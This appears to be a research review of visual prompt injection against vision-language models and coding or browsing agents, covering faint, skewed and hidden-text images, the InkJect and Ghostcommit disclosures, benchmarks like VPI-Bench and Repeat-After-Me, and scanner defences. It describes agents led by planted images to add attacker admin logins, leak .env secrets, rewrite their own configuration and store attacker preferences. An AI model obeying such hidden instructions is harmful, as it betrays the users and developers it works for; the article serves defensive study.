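When the simulations rotated the text 45° within the picture, volunteers still gave it the top rating, but the ASR in a simulated city fell from 72–98% to 36–61%. The effect of size depended on the model. When the object carrying the text filled 5% of the picture, people rated the text 4, or easy to read, and the attack in the simulated city succeeded 84% of the time with GPT-4o but never with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

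Ling and colleagues counted a success whenever the model's output contained the target word. They give the example of "stop", which a navigation system may also output for ordinary reasons. The low success rates at 60° suggest that such coincidences were rare.

### Embedding distance

Testing every combination of model, letter size and distortion is slow, so Balakrishnan and colleagues looked for a quantity that would predict success without running the attack. They used two embedding models, JinaCLIP and Qwen3-VL-Embedding, which convert pictures and text into vectors that can be compared, as CLIP does. For a prompt with text vector t, drawn as an image with vector v, the embedding distance is

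d = | v/|v| − t/|t| |

Dividing by the lengths leaves only the directions of the two vectors. The distance is therefore another way to write s, CLIP's cosine score:

d² = 2 − 2s

The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way, about 1.41 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. The idea is that a model that reads an image of a sentence should represent the image much like the sentence itself. With JinaCLIP, the average distance fell from 1.265 at 6 pixels to 1.090 at 28 pixels, meaning the cosine similarity, s, rose from about 0.20 to 0.41. Heavy blur raised the distance by about 12%.

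The researchers then calculated Pearson's correlation between the distance and the ASR over the twelve letter sizes:

r = Σ(dᵢ − d̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √(Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)²)

Here dᵢ is the average distance at size i, aᵢ is the ASR at that size, and the bars mark averages over all sizes. A value of −1 would mean that ASR falls linearly as distance grows. The correlations were between −0.71 and −0.80 for JinaCLIP and between −0.81 and −0.93 for Qwen3-VL-Embedding.

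Most of this correlation comes from the two smallest sizes, where the models could hardly read the text. Once the text is legible, embedding distance predicts little about how often a model complies. In the published averages for sizes from 10 to 28 pixels alone, the correlations range from −0.59 to +0.80, depending on the pair of models. The correlation is highest for Claude with JinaCLIP because Claude complied most often at 10 pixels, where the distance was still fairly large.

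The correlations with distance also held across the distortions, ranging from −0.63 to −0.99. The weakest, for GPT-4o with Qwen3-VL-Embedding, is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052), although the paper's conclusion describes all of them as significant.

In the formula at the start of this section, embedding distance estimates P(read). It cannot estimate P(obey | read), since GPT-4o and Mistral received the same 20-pixel images, at the same distance, and complied with 7.7% and 73.8% of them respectively. Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest that the measure could help detect attacks while an agent is running. However, the calculation needs t as well as v, so a defender would first have to know the text, which a scanner may have failed to extract. A follow-up by Cisco extends the work to perturbed images.

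### Where people see more than models

Ratings of signs are a rough way to compare human and machine vision. Psychologists measure contrast thresholds by showing a person a pattern at many contrast levels and asking whether they can see it. Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, ran this test on eight open VLMs of up to about 8 billion parameters.

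They used random patterns, not letters, each filtered to contain only coarse or only fine detail. For each level of detail they varied the contrast c, asked the model whether it saw a pattern, and fitted a curve to the share of "yes" answers:

P(c) = 1 − e^(−(c/α)^β)

The parameter α sets the position of the curve, and β sets its steepness. The threshold is the contrast at which the model outputs "yes" half the time, which equals α(ln 2)^(1/β). Sensitivity is 1 divided by the threshold, so a threshold of 2% means a sensitivity of 50.

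No model matched human vision in both the shape and the height of its sensitivity curve. Most were less sensitive than people to coarse patterns, and some were more sensitive to fine ones. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics* (2025) tested image networks without a language model and also found that many were less sensitive to coarse patterns. It suggests that training may have made them less sensitive to gradual changes in brightness, such as those caused by lighting.

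If this carries over to text, models should have an advantage over people with small, faint lettering but not with large, faint shapes. That is uncertain, because slight changes in the wording of the question changed the thresholds, and a model inclined to answer "yes" will look more sensitive than it is. A model also has no viewing distance, so Hernández-Cámara and colleagues assumed 64 pixels per degree, which is typical of a modern display. A different assumption would shift the whole comparison.

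On that scale, the 5-pixel letters at which Cisco's success rates levelled off would cover about 0.08 degrees, close to the limit of human acuity. Small size alone may therefore not stop a person with good eyes from reading the text, if they take the trouble to look.

People can see text that models miss when the letters are large shapes hidden in a picture. For *SemVink*, Li, Cai and Wang (2025) used an image generator to make 112 pictures of ordinary scenes, half with a hidden word and half with a hidden object. The light and dark areas of a street or a landscape form the letters, which can span much of the picture. A person can usually find the word by squinting or stepping back.

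Li and colleagues asked eleven VLMs, including o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about hidden content in pictures, and the models found at most 1.8% of the words. Even when the question contained the hidden word, the best model confirmed it only 5.4% of the time. When the researchers shrank the pictures to between 32 and 128 pixels, the same models read 91% to 100% of the words. Changing the brightness or contrast hardly ever helped.

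Li and colleagues think that at full size the texture of the scene dominates the image vectors and masks the larger pattern. Shrinking the image removes the texture, much as squinting does. Trail of Bits had exploited a similar effect in its image-scaling attack.

Shrinking the pictures does not help every model. *Now You See the Hate* (2026) repeated the test with Qwen2-VL-2B, a smaller relative of two of the models Li and colleagues used. The model identified 17.0% of the hidden words and objects in the original pictures but only 2.7% after shrinking. Given several differently processed versions of each picture, it identified 98.2%.

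## July 2026: the InkJect disclosure and the gap between scanners and models

In a press release of 1 July 2026, the Tel Aviv security company DeepKeep (2026) announced InkJect, an attack on VLMs. The company lists four models as susceptible: Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Mini from OpenAI. Cisco tested an earlier version of Sonnet, 4.5, so good measurements on Sonnet 4.6 would be useful.

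The attack uses either faint or skewed text. The faint version puts white or nearly white letters on a white background, so the image looks blank to people and scanners. The skewed version tilts the text or distorts its perspective, which DeepKeep says was enough to defeat OCR-based scanning while the models still read it accurately. *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, cites DeepKeep's blog for the claim that all four models followed the hidden instructions in both versions.

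Antipov's description of the text as "white or almost white" is more plausible than DeepKeep's "white text on white backgrounds", because text with exactly the same pixel values as its background would not be in the image at all. Neither account gives the text's brightness levels, which affect whether a person could see it. Text one level below white has a contrast ratio of about 1.01:1 and probably nobody could see it, but a person looking for large letters 20 levels below white would find them.

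### An administrator nobody asked for

In DeepKeep's scenario, the attacker puts the picture in a public repository, where a project's code and other files are kept online, rather than sending it to the victim. A coding assistant then comes across it while working on another task. In the demonstration, a developer asked for a basic information page on a website. The assistant also added a member login with administrator credentials, which gave the attacker full control of the site's back end. DeepKeep says the developer got no sign that the assistant had done anything extra. The hidden instruction did not have to override the developer's request because the assistant could carry out both.

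Antipov gives a different version, in which the user asks the assistant to deploy a site from the repository and the assistant creates an administrator account with login details the attacker chose. The assistant would need different permissions in each version. It can add a login to a website's code just by editing files, though the attacker gets in only if the developer publishes that code. To create an account on a running site, it also has to run commands or reach a server. DeepKeep may have tested both, but neither version describes what the assistant was allowed to do.

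The claim that the developer saw no sign of the change depends on how the developer works. Version-control software lists the files that changed, and a login system takes far more code than a page of information. A developer who reads the changes before accepting them would have a good chance of noticing, but one who only opens the finished page might not.

### Missing numbers

DeepKeep says that success rates varied between the models, but its release gives no rates and no number of attempts. Without them, the statement that all four models followed both forms tells us little. If an attack succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

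1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose that each attempt had a 5% chance of success and that DeepKeep tried each form 50 times on each model. The chance of at least one success would be about 92% for any one of the eight combinations of form and model, and about 53% for all eight together. The statement "All four models followed both forms" could therefore be true of an attack that fails 95% of the time as well as one that almost always works.

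The release also doesn't identify the scanners that DeepKeep claims to have beaten, or the software it used to run the models. DeepKeep says it disclosed the problem to OpenAI and Anthropic. The release and the reports by IT-Online and Antipov include no reply from either company and mention no fix or replication. IT-Online repeats the release almost word for word, and Antipov relies on DeepKeep's blog, so all three accounts rest on DeepKeep's own claims.

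DeepKeep sells an "AI Firewall", automated attack testing and other protection for AI systems. In its release, the company claims that existing security architecture has no way to detect the attack, and its chief technology officer, Yossi Altevet, concludes that customers need purpose-built security. DeepKeep's commercial interest is a good reason to ask for the numbers behind the result, though it doesn't make the result false.

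Altevet also says that the same models would have flagged and refused the attack if it had been written as text. This is probably the most important claim in the release, because it would mean that moving an instruction into an image removes a protection that otherwise works. In earlier tests, images made models comply more often in FigStep but less often in Cisco's test. Both used requests for harmful content, though, while an instruction to add a login looks like ordinary work.

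A fair comparison would put the same sentence in a text file in the same repository and give the assistant the same task. Typing the sentence into the chat would change both its format and who appears to be giving the instruction. The experimenter would also have to check that the words reached the model only through the pixels. Vivian (2026), in *AI 黑魔法（10）*, part of a Taiwanese series on AI security, points out that some applications send a picture's file name, description or OCR transcript to the model along with the picture.

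### Was it new?

Earlier research makes it hard to defend DeepKeep's claims that InkJect is a new class of vulnerability and that little more than a single academic paper had addressed this kind of attack. FigStep tested black letters on nearly black backgrounds in 2023 and, according to Schneider, appeared at AAAI, a large AI conference, in 2025. Also in 2025, Zhu measured how often faint text on photographs changed a model's answer, and Cheng and colleagues tested how well models read near-white text on a white background.

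Medical researchers had also tested instructions embedded in images. Vivian describes a February 2025 study in *Nature Communications* in which Clusmann and colleagues printed instructions on medical images in 14-point and 6-point type, some black on white and some black on black to imitate a radiology display. A doctor could have mistaken such an image for a normal scan.

Outside universities, Goodside used off-white text on a white background in 2023, and Chaikin and Sahib used faint text against the Comet browser in October 2025. DeepKeep has a better case if it means only images planted in code repositories. Its contribution would then be a more dangerous setting for a known attack and a claim about scanners that the earlier studies mostly did not test.

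### Scanners and models on the same image

To test that claim, an experimenter has to give the same images to the scanner and the model and count how often the scanner misses the text while the model follows it. Separate success rates aren't enough. Let m be the share of images that the scanner misses, a the share on which the model follows the instruction, and b the share on which both happen. Then

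max(0, m + a − 1) ≤ b ≤ min(m, a)

If m and a are both 60%, b can be anything from 20% to 60%. It would be 36%, their product, only if the two events were independent, which is unlikely. Fainter letters are harder for both the scanner and the model to read, so the model will tend to fail on the same images that the scanner misses. That would push b below 36%.

The closest thing to such a comparison in earlier work is FigStep's test of GPT-4V, which had an OCR check in front of it. Almost invisible text worked better than plain text against GPT-4V, but worse against the open models, which had no such check. A gap between scanner and model would produce this pattern, but the sample is small. The difference with GPT-4V was nine questions out of 50. If the two versions worked equally well, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, assuming the two sets of answers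 are independent.

Whether a scanner can read near-white text depends on how it converts the image to black and white. A fixed threshold loses the letters, but Otsu's method works best on images like the one DeepKeep describes, which contain only the faint text. In such an image, it can recover the sentence even if the text and background differ by a single brightness level. The makers of a scanner that fails on an otherwise blank image could therefore fix it without replacing OCR, so the failure doesn't show that the attack is undetectable.

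The part of the claim about models is better supported, since most of the models that Cheng and colleagues tested could read text that was only five levels from white when told to expect it.

Skewed text is a harder case for classical OCR, but it is hard for models too. An attacker needs a distortion strong enough to stop the scanner from reading the text but mild enough that the model still can. DeepKeep gives no angles for this. Ling's experiment with printed signs suggests that the usable range may be narrow, since most of the attacks succeeded at angles up to 45° and most failed at 60°. Mild perspective may not affect a scanner much. For example, when a camera is two metres from a square sign half a metre wide and level with its middle, the sign's top and bottom edges appear to tilt in opposite directions by less than 3° from 20° to the side, and by about 7° from 45°.

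The gap is harder to predict when the scanner uses neural OCR. A network such as the one in Facebook's Rosetta learns from photographs, as a VLM does, and may share many of the VLM's strengths. Antipov's explanation for the gap is that OCR looks for characters that fit expected patterns, while a multimodal model interprets the picture more broadly. That fits older software fairly well but is less convincing for a neural scanner, and "OCR-based scanning" in DeepKeep's release could mean either kind of scanner.

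The scanner may also have extracted the words and let them through, as the safety filters in FigStep's test did with most of the text they received. A content filter would not normally block a sentence asking for a login page with an administrator account. To rule this out, DeepKeep would need to show that its scanner blocked the same instruction in large black letters. If the scanner let that through as well, the faint colour and the skew did not cause the result.

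Eric (2026), in *多模態注入*, another Taiwanese series, separated these steps in a small test. He ran a model 20 times on four sets of artificial images and predicted only that it would receive the information in all four. He asked separately whether the model obeyed and whether it acted without permission, and he did not predict that low-contrast text would be more dangerous than clear text. Twenty runs can reveal only large differences, but the design would suit a proper test of InkJect if it included a scanner.

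### Ghostcommit

Ten days after DeepKeep's announcement, two researchers disclosed Ghostcommit, a related attack on coding agents. It could steal the whole contents of a project's .env file, where developers often keep passwords and access keys. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* names the researchers as Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga of the ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri-Kansas City.

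Ghostcommit starts with a pull request, a proposal to change a project. According to Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026), the pull request adds a harmless-looking PNG image and AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents. The file tells agents to follow the instructions in the image. A person who reviews the pull request reads the code but is unlikely to open the image. Later, when a developer gives an agent an ordinary task, the agent reads the image, collects the secrets and writes them into the project's code in disguised form. Anyone who can read the code can then recover them.

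Malwarebytes says the instructions in Ghostcommit's image stay hidden because nobody opens the file, so the letters don't need to be faint. Ghostcommit therefore provides little support for DeepKeep's claim about contrast and OCR. It does show that a project can have a gap between scanners and models for a simpler reason, if its review tools skip images. NSFOCUS describes this weakness as a blind spot in how projects review changes. Chattopadhyay and Ediga examined 6,480 pull requests from 300 of the most active public repositories.

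The researchers got their most useful result by running the same model in different harnesses, the software around a model that determines which files it loads, what tools it can use and which rules it works under. In Cursor and Antigravity, Claude Sonnet read the image and copied the secrets into the code. In Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code, the same model read the same instructions and refused, calling the theft of secrets inappropriate. Claude Code refused with every model they tested. They concluded that the harness had more influence than the model on whether secrets leaked.

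Sonnet read the image in all three, so legibility can't explain the difference. Something in the harness changed how likely the model was to obey, but the result doesn't show which of the harness's many features was responsible. Malwarebytes also doesn't report the number of runs. DeepKeep's account is incomplete because it lists four models but no harness, so a developer who uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 can't tell from it whether their own setup is vulnerable.

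*GitInject* (2026) found similar differences when it tested automated pull request review tools with instructions written as ordinary text in the pull request descriptions.

| Instruction | codex-pr-review | gemini-assistant | claude-pr-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal a credential | Succeeded | Not exposed | Failed |
| Approve the change, citing a fake audit notice | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed |

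The first attack failed against the Gemini tool because one setting kept the credential from being saved to disk, where the agent could have read it. The tool's model may have been just as likely to follow the attack's instructions, and it did follow those in the fake audit notice. Unlike Ghostcommit, this comparison changes the model and the tool together, so it can't separate their effects in general, but it does show how a harness can block a theft without the model recognising it.

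On GitHub, attackers can hide instructions more easily in the comments of a project's formatted text files than in an image. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) explains that GitHub never displays these comments, but most agents receive the raw file, which includes them. Some of these agents can run commands and access secrets. However, a text scanner can search the comments for instructions, so an attacker who expects a scan has a reason to use an image instead.

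## September 2026: whether text in an image can override what the user asked

Many of the tests so far did not include a competing task, meaning a legitimate request from the user, although attackers usually face one in practice. The tests by Nagaraja and colleagues and by Balakrishnan and colleagues, for example, had none. A competing task shouldn't make the text in the image harder to read, but it could keep the model from following it.

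In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) wrote 21 pairs of harmless instructions that a model cannot follow together, such as answering in French and answering in German. Six VLMs followed nearly every instruction given alone, whether typed or drawn in an image. When one instruction was typed and the other drawn, the models followed the typed one 2 to 300 times as often as the drawn one, depending on the model.

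### Web pages with a task under way

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 306 cases set in imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an e-mail service. The user asks for something ordinary, such as a summary of the day's news, while a pop-up, message or e-mail tells the agent to do something harmful, such as sending a private file to a stranger. Three language models voted on whether the agent had completed the harmful task, and their verdicts matched human ones 95% of the time. The table gives the share of harmful tasks completed by four of the eight agents.

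| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | E-mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer use | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer use | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, browser use | 100.0% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5, browser use | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |

The browser-use agents could also read the page's HTML, which contained the same instructions as ordinary text. Only the computer-use agents, which worked from screenshots, had to read them from pixels. Cao and colleagues credit Anthropic's defences for the lower rates in the first two rows, but the lack of HTML may explain part of the difference. The two kinds of agent also did not run all the same cases.

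How often an agent attempts the harmful task depends on what the user asked it to do. With the e-mail service, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the harmful task 96.7% of the time when the user had asked for replies to e-mails, and 16.7% when the user had asked for a summary. Replying already involves sending messages, so an instruction to send another fits easily into the task. A warning in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) lowered the rates for some combinations of agent and site and raised them for others.

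Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a person would usually notice these attacks, but they assume that the user has handed over the task and isn't watching.

### An exact tool call or a private detail

In *Repeat-After-Me*, which Meta posted on 7 September 2026, Chen, Tsai and colleagues from Berkeley and Meta set a stricter test. They took 100 scanned documents from the public DocVQA collection, each paired with a user's question, and let the attacker change only the image. They tested three commercial and three open models on two kinds of attack.

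In the first, the system prompt contained an invented person's private details and an instruction not to disclose them. The attack succeeded if the response contained the specific detail the attacker wanted. In the second, the model had a tool it did not need to answer the question, such as one for paying bills. The attack succeeded only if the model called that tool with exactly the attacker's arguments, in a format that software would execute. Merely describing the call or getting one character of an account number wrong counted as a failure. Many earlier studies had counted an attack as successful if it produced a single word.

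The method adds a line of text to the document. After each failure, another language model rewords the line, until the target model produces the desired output or the attempts run out. The table compares this method with plain instructions written in the style of VPI-Bench.

| Model | Tool call, plain instruction | Tool call, new method | Private detail, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 47% | 90% |
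| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 47% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 85% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24% | 96% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 1% | 85% | 82% |

No earlier method had a success rate above 18% on the commercial models. Optimised pixel noise did worse than plain instructions. Chen and colleagues tried three versions of the noise, all computed on other models, and two of them never succeeded.

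The new method allowed up to 1,600 attempts per document, so its success rates are hard to compare with those for a single plain instruction. With that many attempts, a line that worked once in 2,500 tries would still succeed at least once on about 47% of documents. Without the search, the researchers' opening line succeeded on only 4% of documents with Opus 4.7 and 6% with GPT-5.5.

Luck alone can't explain the results, though, because many of the lines also worked with other documents, questions and models. When Chen and colleagues moved a line to a different document with a different question, the tool-call rate was 30% for GPT-5.5 and 56% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Lines developed against Opus 4.7 succeeded 20% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini. These lower rates better indicate the danger of an image planted on a website, because the attacker doesn't know what the user will ask or which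 model will read the image.

The model could also follow the attacker's line and still answer the user's question. In one example, Opus 4.7 correctly answered a question about a document and then disclosed that the invented person, a nurse, had lost her licence. In DeepKeep's account of InkJect, the developer likewise got the answer they wanted.

The models received all these images in the user's message. Agents often receive screenshots as tool output instead, and developers train models to give such output less authority. Chen and colleagues expect their attack to work less well on screenshots received this way, but did not test it. They reported the problem to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and mention no reply or fix in their paper.

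### An agent in a chat channel

Chen and colleagues also simulated OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, in a channel on the chat service Discord. The attacker, a channel member who could send the assistant text and images, tried to make it overwrite one of its own configuration files. OpenClaw loads this file into its system prompt at every start, so a single success could affect later conversations. The system prompt prohibited the model from following instructions in outside content.

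| Attack | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 0% | 32% |
| Text with an image | 90% | 100% |

The researchers searched for effective wording in both conditions, so the image clearly contributed to the difference. But they did not test an image without the attacker's text, and the difference could depend on how the two worked together. The only request came from the attacker, so the experiment did not test a competing task. The attack instead had to overcome warnings in the system prompt and around the message. The researchers then got a real OpenClaw agent to download and run a harmful script in an isolated test environment.

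### A line in plain view

The main results show that models follow text in images against the user's wishes. They provide little evidence about whether an attacker could hide that text from the user, because the line at the top of each document was visible to anyone.

Chen and colleagues did vary the line's appearance for the tool-call attack. They lowered the contrast by changing the colour behind the letters from black (labelled 0) to nearly the colour of the page (238).

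| Appearance of the line | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Background at 128 | 26% | 30% | 82% |
| Background at 178 | 0% | 13% | 82% |
| Background at 238 | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| Letters of 8 pixels | 7% | 5% | 76% |

Making the line fainter or smaller almost stopped the attack from working on Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 but made little difference on Gemini. If the labels are grey levels and the letters were white, text on the last background had a contrast ratio of about 1.16:1, slightly fainter than the near-white sentence in the first section. Gemini's 77% would then be strong evidence that faint text can make a commercial model act against a user's request. However, nobody checked whether people could see the line.

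On the same assumption, the background at 178 gives a ratio of about 2:1. Cheng and colleagues found that older models could read much fainter letters on a plain background, so Opus 4.7 could probably read the line it never obeyed. It may give less weight to text that stands out less.

### What the defences did

Chen and colleagues tested seven simple defences against the tool-call images.

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
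|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Warning to treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Warning to use tools only when the user's message requires it | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| Strong JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halving the resolution, then enlarging the image again | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| OCR transcript without suspected injections | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same, with a warning about text found only in the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
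| Full OCR transcript between two warnings | 21% | 6% | 5% |

With 100 documents, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so small differences could be due to chance. The large differences show that the best defence depends on the model. Warnings in the system prompt worked well for Opus 4.7 and Gemini but poorly for GPT-5.5. Resampling almost stopped the attack on GPT-5.5, but the attack still succeeded 57% of the time on Gemini, which is consistent with Gemini's ability to read small and faint letters.

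For the OCR defences, GPT-5-mini transcribed the page, and the target model received the transcript along with the image. Filtering the transcript was not enough because it removed the attacker's line from the transcript but not from the image. The full transcript worked better than the filtered one on all three models, probably because of the warnings around it, since adding a warning to the filtered version also helped.

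The researchers developed the lines against undefended models and did not search again for lines that would beat each defence. An attacker who did so would probably succeed more often. The paper also gives no figures for how the defences affected ordinary answers, and blurring a page of small print could easily make answers about it worse.

### Typed and drawn instructions

Balakrishnan and colleagues at Cisco found that jailbreak prompts worked better typed than drawn in an image on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Chen and colleagues got high success rates with images, but this doesn't contradict Cisco's result, because they did not also test their lines in a text version of the document. Their rates show that a long search can find lines that work even in an image.

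Zhang, Baroian and colleagues did compare text with images directly for prompt injection. They hid instructions in documents and gave the documents to ten models, first as text and then as images of the same text. Using images never raised the injections' success rate. With user-supplied documents, it lowered the rate from 75% to 0% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 98% to 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

They attribute this to developers teaching models to follow instructions mainly through typed examples. When they trained three open models on harmless instructions drawn as images, the success rate of injections in images rose by 13 to 19 percentage points. If they are right, the difference could shrink as developers train more models to work from screenshots.

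Whether a jailbreak works also depends on whether the model refuses harmful requests. Safety training can work less well on images than on text, as it apparently did in some of the open models FigStep tested, and then using an image helps the attacker. A model that refuses equally well in both forms but follows instructions in images less readily would show Cisco's pattern.

Some of Cisco's difference also comes from the prompts, about 23% of which used GCG, a technique that adds a computed string of characters to a request. On GPT-4o, these prompts succeeded 76.4% of the time when typed and 4.9% when drawn, and they account for more than half of that model's total drop. The strings were designed for typed input, so it isn't surprising that they lost their effect when drawn.

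### Adding to an answer or replacing it

In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested in November whether it matters how much of the user's task an instruction displaces. They put instructions into 191 sources, as text and as page images, and asked six models a question about each source. Some instructions told the model to add a marker after its answer, and others told it to replace the answer with a fixed phrase. The table shows how often four of the models followed the instructions.

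| Model | Add, text | Add, image | Replace, text | Replace, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.0% | 47.3% | 30.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.0% | 0.0% | 29.5% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8% | 5.0% | 98.7% | 78.0% |

When text in an image told Gemini to add something to its answer, it often did, but it almost never abandoned the answer when told to. Qwen3-VL-8B showed the opposite pattern, so testing a model with one kind of instruction can give a badly wrong estimate of its resistance to another.

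Liu and colleagues also measured whether models could read the instructions separately from whether they followed them. On a smaller set of sources, Gemini could transcribe 91% of the instructions in images that told it to add a marker, but it followed 38%. GPT-5-nano transcribed 52% and followed none. When the user gave permission to follow the source's instructions, Gemini followed those on the same pages every time.

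Repeated attempts made the attack more successful, as in the Berkeley study. For Qwen3-VL-8B, instructions to add a marker succeeded 37 percentage points less often in images than in text with one attempt per source. With eight attempts and a layout that made the instructions more effective, the difference was 3 points. For GPT-5-nano, the difference remained clear at every number of attempts.

Claude Haiku 5.5 had a perfect score against images, but it was less resistant as an agent. *MemHarmBench* (2026) tested the same model in Claude Code on a page where it had to rank sellers. One seller's image contained an instruction to remember to put that seller first in future. The agent saved the instruction to its memory in 52.5% of cases, compared with 60% when the instruction was text. In a new session, without the page, it followed the stored preference in 40% of all cases, compared with 2.5%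 after an ordinary image. The instruction did not call for a change to the current ranking, so it hardly conflicted with the user's task.

Attackers can also present an instruction as a step in the user's task. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), pop-ups on imitation websites showed ordinary requests, such as a security check or a notice to sign in again. The visible text didn't reveal the button's harmful destination. Agents running on Qwen3-VL-8B with no defence completed the attacker's task in about 90% of runs. Several defences had almost completely stopped the explicit pop-ups from VPI-Bench, but when the researchers adapted the new pop-ups to each defence, the attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average.

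## Defences: recovering the text, training the model, limiting what it can do

An instruction in an image does harm only if the scanner misses it, the model obeys it and the agent has the means to carry it out. Extending the earlier formula for the attack success rate to cover all of this gives

P(harm) = P(missed) × P(obeyed | missed) × P(carried out | obeyed)

Better scanning lowers the first factor, model training lowers the second, and tighter permissions lower the third. If each were 10%, only one attempt in 1,000 would do harm, so a defence can be worth having even if it often fails on its own.

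### Making faint text visible to the scanner

A scanner can recover near-white text by contrast stretching. The program finds the lowest and highest levels in the image and spreads everything between them over the full scale:

v′ = 255 × (v − v_min) / (v_max − v_min)

In the near-white sentence from the first section, the text's pixel value changes from 235 to 0, and the background stays at 255. The text becomes black on white, and its contrast ratio rises from about 1.2:1 to 21:1.

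If the picture also contains a black headline, the lowest level is already 0 and the formula changes nothing. The program therefore has to stretch small regions separately, each larger than a letter but small enough to leave the headline out. It should also treat red, green and blue separately, because text can differ from its background in hue and still vanish in greyscale, as it did in Citizen Lab's images for WeChat.

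Stretching the contrast amplifies noise as well as text. Expanding a range of 20 levels to 255 multiplies each difference by 12.75, so compression noise of 2 levels grows to about 25. On blank paper, the formula would turn the grain into black specks, so programs usually cap the amplification. The method also does little for faint letters on fur or grass, where the photograph already fills much of the scale. Those letters are also harder for models to read, so the scanner works best on plain backgrounds, where it is most needed.

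*SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler version of this idea. The program copies each screenshot, inverts every pixel brighter than level 240 in the copy, and runs OCR on both images. White at 255 becomes black, while near-white text at 235 is unchanged, so it appears as pale letters on black. Ordinary black text on white disappears in the copy because its background also turns black, but OCR can still find it in the original.

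The cut-off also means that some text stays faint. If the text is at 250 on a white background of 255, the program inverts them to 5 and 0, which leaves the letters as faint as before. Cheng and colleagues found that most of the models they tested could read text at that level. The program also leaves faint text on dark backgrounds unchanged.

SnapGuard caught 66% of 2,185 attack images, and 57% when Du and colleagues left out the inverted copy. The gain from including the copy is an average over eight kinds of attack, most of which do not rely on faint text, so it is a poor measure of how many faint instructions the method recovers. Some of the remaining detections come from a separate check for images with unusually little variation in local detail. That check would probably flag an almost blank picture even if OCR found no words in it, but it might also flag a plain slide.

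### Skew, scale and the right copy

A scanner can try to straighten a warped caption that has no visible frame by applying many corrections and keeping any that produce readable words. In Ling and colleagues' experiment with printed signs, most attacks had stopped working by 60°, so the scanner need not search much beyond that angle.

The search can still be slow. Rotations at 15° intervals, combined with five sideways and five vertical tilts, make 24 × 5 × 5 = 600 copies. SnapGuard takes about 1.8 seconds for its two OCR passes, so 600 passes would take around nine minutes. A practical scanner would first use a neural network to find areas that might contain text, and correct only those. None of the eight attacks in SnapGuard's test is based on skewed text, so the results do not show how well OCR would read it.

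The scanner should also check copies of each image at several sizes. Enlarging an image can help OCR read very small letters, while shrinking it can reveal words whose letters span the whole picture, as it did for the models in *SemVink*. Because resizing can reveal text, the scanner should also check every tile and the small overview that the model receives. A company that sends images to someone else's model may not know how that model's software resizes them. It can avoid most of this uncertainty by shrinking each image to a size the software won't change and scanning the result. It should also scan the downloaded file, because a website can send a different picture on the next request.

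Showing users the copy of the image that the model receives, as Trail of Bits recommends, is not enough for near-white text, because that copy looks as blank as the original. The program would have to display the contrast-stretched version beside it. This could help someone who uploads a single picture, but it would do little for someone whose agent takes 30 screenshots while they are away.

NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* describes instructions that contain no text for a scanner to recover. Its security testers showed models rows of pictures, such as a printer, a person waving and a globe, which the models interpreted as "print hello world" and turned into code. NVIDIA concludes that OCR filters are becoming ineffective and that defenders should check what a model is about to do. The post shows individual demonstrations and gives no success rates. Picture puzzles convey e-mail addresses and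 account numbers poorly, so an attacker who needs exact details will usually still need letters and digits, which better scanning can find.

### Watermarks and false alarms

A scanner that recovers faint text will find a lot of it in harmless images. Photo agencies put their names across pictures, offices mark documents "draft" in pale grey, and designers print decorative words in nearly the same colour as the background. A scan of thin paper can pick up the writing on the back. Blocking every image with faint text would block all of these.

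The scanner can do better by comparing its two transcripts. A person is most likely to have missed the words that OCR finds only in the stretched copy, so the scanner can check those words for requests. A hidden request for an administrator account deserves more attention than the hidden word "sample", which requests nothing. The scanner then treats faintness as one piece of evidence among several, much as the best spam filters treated obscured text.

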